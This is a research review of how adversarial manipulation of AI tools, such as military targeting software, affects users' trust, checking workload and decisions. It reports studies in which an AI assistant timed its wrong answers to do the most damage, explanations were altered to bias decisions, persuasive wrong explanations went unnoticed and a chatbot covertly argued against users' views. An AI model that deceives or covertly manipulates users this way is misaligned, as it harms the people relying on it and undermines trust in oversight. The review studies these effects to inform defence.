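A user who gives errors five times the weight of correct outputs needs to see about 99% accuracy before her trust reaches 0.95. If an adversary's interference lowers the accuracy she sees from 95% to 90%, her trust falls by 15 points, compared with five if she weighted errors and correct outputs equally. Her trust also recovers slowly. To return to 0.95, its level just before the error in the first example, she needs to see 20 more correct outputs if the error counts once, and 100 if it counts five times.

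These figures apply only to errors the analyst notices. If she misses an error, she counts that output as correct and trusts the system more.

The weight of five is an illustration, but there is evidence for the model's general form. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version in which the starting totals and the weights for successes and failures vary by person. They tested it on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detector was imperfect, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received each person's first ten ratings and one more every ten trials after that. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, failures carried more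 weight than successes.

The model did not fit every participant. Some people's trust rose and fell in ways it could not predict, and four reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. An organisation that plans around an average user could therefore misjudge quite a few of its staff.

The model's final figure also does not depend on where an error falls in the sequence or how serious it is. Both matter in the other experiments, so the model cannot reproduce the results that Freel and colleagues obtained. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead treated trust as a hidden, partly emotional state that shifts as people work with a system. Their model predicted people's reliance in experiments better than several alternatives, though they did not set out to measure how much one error reduces trust.

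Guo and Yang assume that the system's reliability stays constant and that the user learns immediately whether each output was right. Neither assumption is safe when someone may be tampering with the system. If an adversary broke in yesterday, last month's thousand correct labels are a poor guide to today's. An analyst who suspects a break-in has good reason to weigh a new error heavily, and the resulting sharp fall in trust is a mistake only if the system is still as reliable as it was.

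### Blaming the wrong adviser

In the experiments so far, people knew which system had produced the error. Commanders, though, often use several tools at once and learn the results much later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval battle game to study this situation. The 26 participants, all video game players, divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI advised them on attack and another on defence.

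Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss. Many blamed one of the two advisers, sometimes the wrong one. The sample is small, and a game is very different from a command post. Still, the result suggests that distorting one tool could reduce users' trust in another tool they use alongside it, even if nobody has tampered with the second.

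People may also blame the person who used the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports that when a technician who worked with AI failed, people's trust in the technician fell on all three of the study's measures, while their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. If commanders react the same way, an analyst who passes on a manipulated label could damage her own reputation but not the software's.

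### When users stop following the system

Fan and colleagues argue that visible attacks are self-limiting because the errors lower users' trust. Users then go back to their own judgement, and later attacks no longer affect their decisions.

A simulation of ten consecutive decisions illustrated the loop. The simulated user follows the AI as long as a reliance score stays at 0.7 or above, and otherwise decides alone. The score starts at 0.8. After each decision, the new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the user's latest assessment of the AI. A single poor assessment of 0.2 lowers the starting score to 0.68, so the user stops following the AI. Extra attacks produced more wrong decisions only up to a point, after which the number levelled off or fell because the user was no longer following the AI.

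The users were simulated, and the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. Real users rarely have such a sharp threshold, and they may keep following a system they distrust because they have no time to do anything else. In the main simulation, the user was right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%, so giving up on the AI improved the user's decisions. With other accuracy figures, Fan and colleagues found that less accurate users were much more vulnerable to attack.

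The simulation also counts only wrong decisions, not those made slowly or never made. A targeting cell that stopped using Maven would be safe from further false labels but would lose the labour savings, and an adversary who wanted to slow the cell down would have no reason to attack again.

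## What happens when the distortion goes unnoticed?

In most experiments so far, people could see at least some of the system's errors. If an adversary plants errors that an analyst misses, her trust falls only when somebody discovers the manipulation, perhaps weeks later, and by then she has used the same software for many other decisions. Because trust can stay high as long as the manipulation goes undetected, high trust doesn't show that a system is sound.

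### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), who simulated ten consecutive decisions in another study, tested this problem in *When AI Persuades*. They recruited 205 people from an American university and Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to history. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time and gave a reason.

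The explanations varied in four ways. Some used step-by-step reasoning, while others used an analogy or another form of argument. Some included citations and statistics or equations as evidence. The tone was neutral, sympathetic or flattering, and the text was plain or used formatting such as bullet points and bold type. Before the study, the researchers discarded the least convincing explanations, as a real attacker presumably would.

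The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap, which is average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations minus average trust in right answers with ordinary ones. A gap of zero means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more. The trust-retention ratio is the first average divided by the second.

| Ratings | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Gap |
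|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.81 | 4.43 | −0.38 |
| Participant judged by the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Participant judged by own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |

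Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row. In about 65% of ratings, participants said they had judged by the explanation itself, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the retention ratio was 99%. But this row leaves out most of the people who were able to spot a wrong answer, since someone who knows the answer will tend to say so when asked for a reason. Across all ratings the ratio was 92%, which is probably the fairer figure. (Both ratios look a little worse than they should because the scale starts at 1. Someone who gave every wrong answer the lowest possible score would still "retain" about a fifth of their trust.)

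Even the fairer figure is bad, because anyone who could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones would have shown a gap of several points. Although the averages are close to the middle of the scale, ratings varied widely for right and wrong answers alike, so participants trusted some answers a good deal and others very little. Their ratings were only loosely related to which answers were right. The study recorded only ratings, so it doesn't show how often anyone would have acted on a wrong answer.

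### Which questions and which people

People were worst at judging answers they were least able to check. They trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly and significantly more on hard ones (p = 0.009). They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business, but not in mathematics, history or law. Fan and colleagues suggest that an explanation in a fact-heavy field can sound authoritative even when the answer is wrong, whereas people can follow a mathematical or legal argument and notice that it fails.

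People generally trusted explanations with citations and statistics the most, and found a neutral tone more convincing than sympathy or flattery. The best combination of features produced a gap of +0.91. The broad pattern is believable, because a calm paragraph with a reference resembles what an expert would write. The ranking of individual combinations is much less reliable, because there were 126 possible combinations and fewer than 1,900 ratings of right answers to compare them with, or about 15 for each. All ten of the least convincing combinations used equations, which appeared only in the mathematics and logic questions, where people were good at spotting errors anyway.

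Education and age made some difference. The gap in trust between wrong and right answers was about −0.2 for people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, and nearly −0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's. People aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (−0.14, not significant), while every older group did tell them apart. Participants who somewhat trusted AI at the outset gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.80, compared with 3.86 from those who somewhat distrusted it. The paper also counts people who strongly trusted AI among the most vulnerable, but there were only about five of them, and their trust fell more on wrong answers than anyone else's.

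### Thirty wrong answers and very little lost trust

Visible errors affect later trust, but in this experiment participants' ratings depended almost entirely on the explanation in front of them. Ratings were 0.37 points higher when the current answer was right, while whether the previous answer had been right made a difference of only 0.01 points.

Trust did fall slowly, by an average of 0.005 points per question. Over 40 questions, which included thirty wrong answers, it fell about 0.2 points, or 3% of the scale's range. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, a single serious false alarm at the end of a military task lowered trust by 21% of the range. The comparison is rough because participants in that experiment rated the classifier as a whole, while participants in this survey rated one explanation at a time. But the survey participants' overall trust in AI did not change much either.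 About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

Fan and colleagues also report a much steeper decline among people who kept detecting attacks. The average rating for the next question was 4.1 after one detection and close to 2 after ten in a row. This is not strong evidence that repeated detection destroys trust, because the study counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. A person who rates ten answers in a row that low probably rates nearly everything low, so the people with long streaks include some who were suspicious from the start as well as some who became suspicious. The slow decline across all participants is the more reliable result, though boredom could account for part of it.

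### Decisions that change while trust does not

Two other experiments measured what people did. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), people recruited online made simple judgements with an AI's help, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI also showed how much each fact about the case had counted towards its recommendation. For some participants, the researchers kept the AI's recommendations the same but altered these explanations to push decisions against a particular group, such as women or Black defendants.

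The altered explanations made people's decisions less fair. On each of four tasks, the researchers compared how often two kinds of mistake affected one group and the other. Three of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant increase in unfairness, and a fourth came close. Each task showed some sign of the effect, though not on both measures. Yet participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as other participants rated the genuine ones.

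Those ratings don't quite prove that the changes were undetectable. Nobody saw both versions side by side, and the survey asked what people thought of the explanations, not whether anyone had tampered with them. But an analyst at work would also see only one explanation and have no particular reason to be suspicious. Li and Yin also altered explanations to help people. These changes made decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks, and people did not notice them either.

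In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put 75 university students into teams of three to play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points it had placed on correct answers. The assistant was honest and 75% accurate for the first ten rounds. For the last fifteen, without the teams being told, it timed its wrong answers to do the most damage.

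Teams scored lower with both versions of the hostile assistant than their early rounds predicted. The drop was clear for one version (p < 0.01) but could have been chance for the other (p = 0.12). Players learned the correct answer after every round, so they could see the assistant's errors but did not know its intentions. They gradually gave its answers fewer points, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. The researchers also had language models divide the points using records of the same games, and the hostile assistant lowered the models' scores too. Asking a second AI to decide whom to trust may therefore not solve the problem.

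This study was small, and no team played the last fifteen rounds with an honest assistant or one that was wrong at random, so the results can't separate the effect of well-timed lies from that of inaccuracy alone. The US Army Research Office funded the work, but the teams played trivia, where immediate feedback makes false answers easier to notice. An analyst who passes on a false label may wait weeks to learn the truth, if she ever does. Musaffar and colleagues expect that the damage could be greater without immediate feedback, though they also note that their attacker needed that feedback to plan its lies.

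### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence that hidden influence can be weak comes from a field experiment on politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

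The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, a measure of how much people's opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36.

This experiment suggests that an adversary who slanted a chatbot's answers for a couple of months would only slightly change what analysts using it believe about a foreign government. It is the closest available test of that scenario. It is larger, longer and more realistic than the other studies of hidden influence described here, so it deserves a good deal of weight on the question of lasting beliefs.

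The chatbot study is less informative about individual decisions. The chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, whereas an analyst may ask her software about the same subject all day. The chatbot also had to change opinions people already held, but the analyst usually has no opinion about a vehicle under some trees until the software labels it. An attacker who wants one launcher to escape needs to mislead her only about that launcher.

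*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. The open conversation in the field experiment was persuasion, whereas a false label deceives the analyst about a fact and may give them no argument to inspect.

Unnoticed distortion seems to do most of its harm one decision at a time. Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations affected the answer at hand but had little effect on the next, and Velez and colleagues found that the effects of hidden arguments barely accumulated over eight weeks. Some caution about short experiments is still reasonable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points to studies in which AI out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers, but finds no evidence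 of similar effects in the real world.

### Would trained operators notice more?

None of the participants in these experiments was a trained operator doing their own job. Training should help, because people who know a subject can check answers against that knowledge. In the trust experiment, participants who judged by their own knowledge had a gap of −1.29, compared with −0.06 for those who judged by the explanation. An experienced imagery analyst will catch many false labels that a student would accept.

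That protection is weakest where organisations most want the software. An analyst needs little help identifying a tank in an open field, but she relies on the software to identify a blurred shape under trees. If the pattern for hard questions holds for experts, a persuasive explanation would do the most damage in such cases. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and others in which misleading explanations of a simpler kind of model fooled experts, so expertise is not a complete defence.

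Fan and colleagues suggest that their results are a lower bound for more complex settings, where users may be under time pressure and see more than plain text, but this is debatable. Their survey warned participants who left the page and excluded nine who kept doing so, which made it hard to look anything up. An analyst can sometimes pull up an older image or ask a colleague. She also knows that a mistake could kill someone, while the participants had little reason to care whether an answer about business management was right. An analyst with one minute per vehicle and no second source may do no better than the participants, but one with ten minutes and an independent sensor probably would. The evidence doesn't show how much better, and it would be a mistake to apply the 92% figure to a targeting cell.

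### When somebody finds out

Discovering manipulation changes how people treat a system, at least in political conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants were told beforehand that a chatbot was designed to persuade them, and were shown its instructions. This disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 policy issues by an estimated two points or more each, while a simple label had little effect. However, these participants knew the chatbot's purpose before it had influenced them, whereas an analyst who learns of an attack afterwards has already acted on the advice.

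The simple model of trust from the previous section illustrates how discovering the errors might affect her trust. Suppose she has used the software for a month and seen 200 labels, all of which looked right. Her trust is 201/202, or more than 0.99. Investigators then tell her that 20 of the labels were false. She moves those 20 from the count of correct labels to the count of errors, and her trust drops to 0.90 if an error counts once and 0.64 if it counts five times. She would have ended the month at the same figure if she had noticed each error as it happened. Because she didn't, she acted on all 20 false labels with almost complete trust, and her trust then fell all at once.

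Her trust falls more if the investigators know that someone interfered with the system during the month but can't say which labels were false. She then can't count any of the 200 labels as a success or a failure. If that month was her only experience of the software, her trust returns to its starting value of 0.5.

Engineers will normally try to repair a system once they discover an attack, so users who trusted it too much during the attack may trust it too little afterward, just as it becomes reliable again. This is a prediction from a simple model, since none of these experiments told people that someone had manipulated the system they had been using and then measured their trust again.

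Once the manipulation is discovered, past decisions also come into doubt. American forces using Maven struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If an adversary had manipulated such a system for a week at that pace, investigators would have some 2,400 strikes to review. Even if only one in a hundred had been based on a false output, they might have to review all of them to find those 24.

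## Why can a few more errors make a system much less useful?

When a system makes more errors, the organisation has to deal with their consequences, and its people spend more time separating bad outputs from good ones. If targets are rare or mistakes are very harmful, a change in the error rate that barely shows in a test score can multiply the checking several times.

### Rare targets

Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. (These figures, like the costs and times in later examples, are invented.) The software flags 95 of the 100. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless vehicles it flags, is 1%, so it also flags 99 of the other 9,900. The analyst gets 194 alerts, of which 95 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 49%.

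An adversary then interferes and raises the false alarm rate to 3%.

| | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 99 | 297 |
| Total alerts | 194 | 392 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 24% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 99% | 97% |

A tester who looked only at the bottom row would see a slightly worse system, but the analyst would get twice as many alerts, three quarters of them wrong. If her team has time to examine only 194 alerts, about half the total, and can't tell which are the most promising, it will confirm roughly 47 hostile vehicles instead of 95. The adversary causes this loss without hiding any vehicles from the software.

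This happens because harmless vehicles vastly outnumber hostile ones. The positive predictive value is *hs*/(*hs* + *f*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *h* is the share of hostile vehicles that the software flags, and *f* is the false alarm rate. If half the vehicles were hostile, the same rise in the false alarm rate would lower the positive predictive value only from 99% to 97%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses systems that flag people, finds that alerts become unreliable once the expected number of false flags is comparable to the number of true ones. The vehicle software had already reached that point before the attack, with 99 false flags to 95 true ones.

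Medical laboratories have the same problem when they use AI to find rare mistakes, such as a tube containing the wrong patient's blood. Overall accuracy can look good while staff struggle with false alerts, so *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), the number of alerts per specimens tested and the work of reviewing them.

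A system with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if its false alerts take little time to dismiss. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, an AI checked 800 consecutive reports for mistakes, and only 56.5% of its alerts were correct. Reviewing reports with the AI was still faster than proofreading without it. A radiologist can check an alert by rereading a sentence in seconds, but an analyst may need much longer to rule out a blurred shape under some trees.

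### When a check is worth its cost

The analyst also has to decide whether to check the vehicles that the software did not flag. Suppose *c* is the time and effort a check takes, *L* is the harm from acting on a wrong output, measured in the same units, and *e* is the chance that the output is wrong. Skipping the check causes an average harm of *eL*, so checking is worthwhile when *e* is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is 1,000 times *c*, the threshold is 0.1%.

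Before any attack, the software leaves 9,806 vehicles unflagged, and five of them are hostile. Each has about a 0.05% chance of being hostile, which is below the threshold. Checking them all would take 9,806 units to prevent 5,000 units of harm, so the analyst should check none. Now suppose the adversary makes the software miss 20 hostile vehicles instead of five. The chance rises to 0.2%, and the expected harm to 20,000 units, so the analyst should check all 9,821 unflagged vehicles. The 15 extra errors in 10,000 outputs therefore add about 164 hours of work, at a minute per vehicle.

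The attack increases the workload more than it increases the harm. At an error rate of exactly 0.1%, checking everything costs the same as checking nothing, so an analyst who picks the wrong policy near that threshold loses little. In the example, the attack raises the lowest cost she can achieve from 5,000 units to 9,821, a serious increase but less than double. Staffing is probably the bigger problem, because few teams have 164 hours to spare. She is also unlikely to know the error rate this precisely, since even at the higher rate she would have to check about 500 unflagged vehicles to expect to find one error.

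### Checks that fail

This calculation assumes that a check always finds the error and that delay adds no cost. Slow or unreliable checks raise the threshold, which can make it rational to tolerate manipulation. If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, the threshold rises to *c*/(*dL*). When checks catch half the errors, the threshold is 0.2%, and checking the attacked system barely breaks even. If checks are perfect but delay adds 4 units to the cost of each one, the threshold is 0.5%, so the analyst should check nothing and accept the 20 missed vehicles.

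Checks can also introduce errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier whose answer replaces the majority answer of several AI systems. The benefit of a check is the majority's error rate minus the verifier's. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time under ordinary conditions, so if its answers replaced outputs that were wrong only 0.2% of the time, there would be ten times as many errors. The paper also considers faults that affect both the verifier and the systems it checks, which may make the verifier wrong half the time or always. Comparing a vehicle with an older image is similarly unreliable if the adversary has altered the archive too.

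One way to save time is to start with a quick check and do a thorough one only when the first leaves doubt. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) points out that this involves a trade-off, because keeping both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rare may require doing the thorough check more often.

People are not very good at catching rare errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), online participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with simulated software drawing a box around what it identified as the T. When the software was very accurate, participants became less likely to notice its mistakes. They did much worse when the software missed a T than when it boxed the wrong shape. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) found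 a similar gap among 96 people monitoring automated displays, who overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

Professional experience may not help people much in catching rare errors. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to compare faces with identity documents. Some participants, including border officers and police, checked documents for a living. Both professionals and lay people accepted a larger share of the fakes when 10% of the documents were fake than when half were. The error rates in the vehicle example are far below 10%, so an analyst looking for a handful of planted errors would probably miss many of them.

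### One bad output among 200

Suppose staff learn that someone has tampered with a batch of 200 outputs. One is false, but it looks like all the others, so staff may need to check all 200 to clear the batch. At six minutes per check, that takes 20 staff-hours.

If reviewers know that exactly one of 200 outputs is false, they can stop when they find it, which takes about 100 checks on average. If there could be more, they have to check all 200. Random sampling doesn't help much, because checking 100 outputs gives only an even chance of including a single false one, and a 90% chance takes 180 checks.

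As the number of outputs grows, people must do more checking, even though the adversary does no more work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which an AI-generated document has a 50% chance of containing two false claims. To be at least 80% confident that the document is sound, a reader must check five claims and find no errors if it contains ten claims, or check 40 and find none if it contains 80.

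These figures again depend on every check being correct, but someone who has just examined 150 correct outputs may well accept the false one.

### Alerts and silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting on its alerts, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means taking no precautions when it is silent. An analyst's compliance should depend on how often the alerts are correct, and her reliance on how often there is no hazard when the system is silent.

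In the vehicle example, raising the false alarm rate to 3% halves the chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile, but the chance that an unflagged vehicle is hostile stays at about 0.05%. The analyst should be more sceptical of alerts, but she has no new reason to search the vehicles that the software did not flag.

It isn't clear that people judge a system's alerts separately from its lack of alerts. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 participants performed a simulated flight task with a warning system that was right 60% or 90% of the time. False alarms affected how they responded to alerts but not how they responded when there was no alert. Matzen and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that false alarms and misses each weaken both responses, and that false alarms do the most damage to people's willingness to follow alerts. If false alarms also make an analyst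 doubt the software when it gives no alert, she may waste hours searching vehicles that it classified correctly.

People can also keep following worthless alerts. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. The warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging, as a box drawn on a satellite image would be.

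### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity because they want to miss as few dangers as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

Some of the best evidence comes from airport security staff. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, describes an experiment in which screeners searched simulated X-ray images of bags. Software raised alarms by drawing red frames around possible explosives. When half the alarms were correct, screeners followed 48% of them. In two other versions of the software, about 30% of the alarms were correct, and screeners followed 28% of them with one version and 32% with the other.

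One of those two versions caught 86% of the explosives but raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags. Screeners using it ignored about half the correct alarms on bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic mass. As a result, the screener and the software together did worse on bare explosives than the software alone. Screeners followed correct alarms more often than false ones and dismissed most of the false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. They followed about as many alarms as there were real threats, but some of the alarms they followed were false.

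Alarms may be wrong even more often at real checkpoints. CASRA says that simulated explosives, which airports use to test their staff, appear in only 1–2% of the images a screener sees. At that rate, software that catches 86% of explosives and has a 20% false alarm rate would be right in only about 4–8% of its alarms. If screeners still matched their behaviour to the software's record, they would ignore nearly all of its alarms. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test alarms this unreliable.

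Alerts with a low positive predictive value are usually still worth checking. After the attack in the vehicle example, an alert has a 24% chance of being correct. If missing a hostile vehicle is 1,000 times as bad as spending time on a check, an alert is worth checking as long as that chance is above 0.1%. The analyst should check such an alert before acting on it, and may dismiss it unchecked only if she has run out of time.

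### Does distrust spread to other tools?

An analyst who loses trust in one tool may also begin to doubt her other tools. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied this with 36 people who monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one. Later studies found the same effect with four and eight gauges, so it does not seem to depend on the faulty aid being half the system. In the eight-gauge study, false alarms lowered trust in the other aids more than misses did.

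Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Those who imagined the fault trusted unrelated equipment less. A faulty fuel warning light in an imaginary rental car had a similar effect on another group. These surveys show that people readily say they would distrust other devices, but not whether they would stop using them.

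In other experiments, distrust spread little or not at all. In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, distrust in one function of an automated component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent one. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), 82 students operated the lights in a simulated house. The automation worked perfectly until the living room lights began to fail 40% of the time. When each room had its own voice assistant, trust fell only for the living room. When a single assistant controlled all four rooms, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21 on a 100-point scale, while trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65. Lopez and colleagues interpret that rise as a sign that these students judged the system as a whole.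 It could equally mean that the reliable rooms looked better beside a bad one. Both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the living room.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that distrust spreads more when people are busy or short of time. Most of the experiments lasted under an hour, and the few that ran over several days tended to find that people judged each component separately. An analyst with a minute per vehicle works under the kind of pressure that seems to encourage spread, but she may also have months of experience with each tool, and it is not known which matters more.

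The public may generalise more broadly than operators do. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalised from one government algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one official's failure to another official. They appeared to see algorithms as much alike. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly found that one chatbot's bad behaviour lowered people's moral judgements of chatbots in general.

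### When it makes sense to doubt everything

Doubting a second tool is reasonable if both might have the same fault. Suppose the second tool is normally wrong 0.05% of the time, but would be wrong 5% of the time if someone had tampered with its data. The worse a mistake would be, the less suspicion the analyst needs to justify checking all the tool's outputs. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a check, she should check them all once she believes the chance of tampering is just over 1%. If a mistake is only 100 times as bad, she should wait until the chance is about 19%.

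An error in one tool is a reason to suspect another if both use the same data feed, network or underlying model. An error caused by snow on one camera is little reason to suspect other tools. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy their algorithms from various contractors or build them in-house, so the systems are unlikely to be similar, and distrusting all of them because one failed would usually be an overreaction. That argument is weaker for tools built on the same commercial language model.

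Checking a tool's outputs is also very different from abandoning it. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models a person working with a warning system and finds that their joint performance moves towards what the person could do alone if the person trusts the system too little, and towards what the system could do alone if the person trusts it too much. If the system is poor, too much trust can therefore make the result worse than the person would achieve unaided. The combination helps most when the two are about equally good at telling threats from harmless cases.

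In the vehicle example, the software remains very useful after its false alarms triple. The analyst has 392 alerts to examine, which takes about six and a half hours at a minute each. Without the software, she would have to examine all 10,000 vehicles, which would take 167 hours. Rejecting all of its output would be an overreaction as long as she had good reason to think that the attack had only added false alarms. If the adversary might also have hidden targets, she would have to search the unflagged vehicles as well, and the software would save her almost no work.

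## Do soldiers and officials trust AI too much or too little?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. A smaller set of studies tested cadets, military officers and police, and on the whole found little sign that users defer to AI simply because it is AI. This is surprising because lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI often assume that its users will approve whatever it recommends. However, these studies measured different things, and none observed people doing their real jobs.

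### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest survey, which covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

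Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people switched answers after receiving AI advice. They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with no background switch 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. They argue that people who know a little about AI feel able to judge it but don't know its limits.

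The rise in switching looks better supported than the later fall. The published coefficients give a rate of 16% only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, they give about 19%, roughly the same as for complete beginners. They also put the peak at a score of about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of participants scored, so "a little knowledge" means more than most of them had. In the raw averages, though, the peak comes earlier, close to the average score of 0.23.

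Switching answers also does not necessarily mean trusting too much. On average, participants correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly been tested extensively. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants could not easily discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds. The survey is decent evidence of who is open to AI advice, but much weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

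When the survey described the adviser as well tested, people switched their answers most often for a human, but when it described the adviser as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

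| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of that advice was wrong, so wrong advice changed people's answers at roughly double the rate shown in the table. Kahn and colleagues also modelled the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. They estimated the rate at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

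The bottom row of the table is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Taken literally, the figures mean that participants rejected well over 80% of the right advice. But the counts appear to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her own would count as having rejected its advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so if they did nearly as well in the easier rounds, most of their "rejections" were probably of this kind. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore very weak evidence on whether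 soldiers are as averse to algorithms as civilians.

The same design feature probably makes the cadets' resistance to wrong advice look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. Cadets seem to have been right initially more often, so there were more chances to mislead them, yet wrong advice did so less often.

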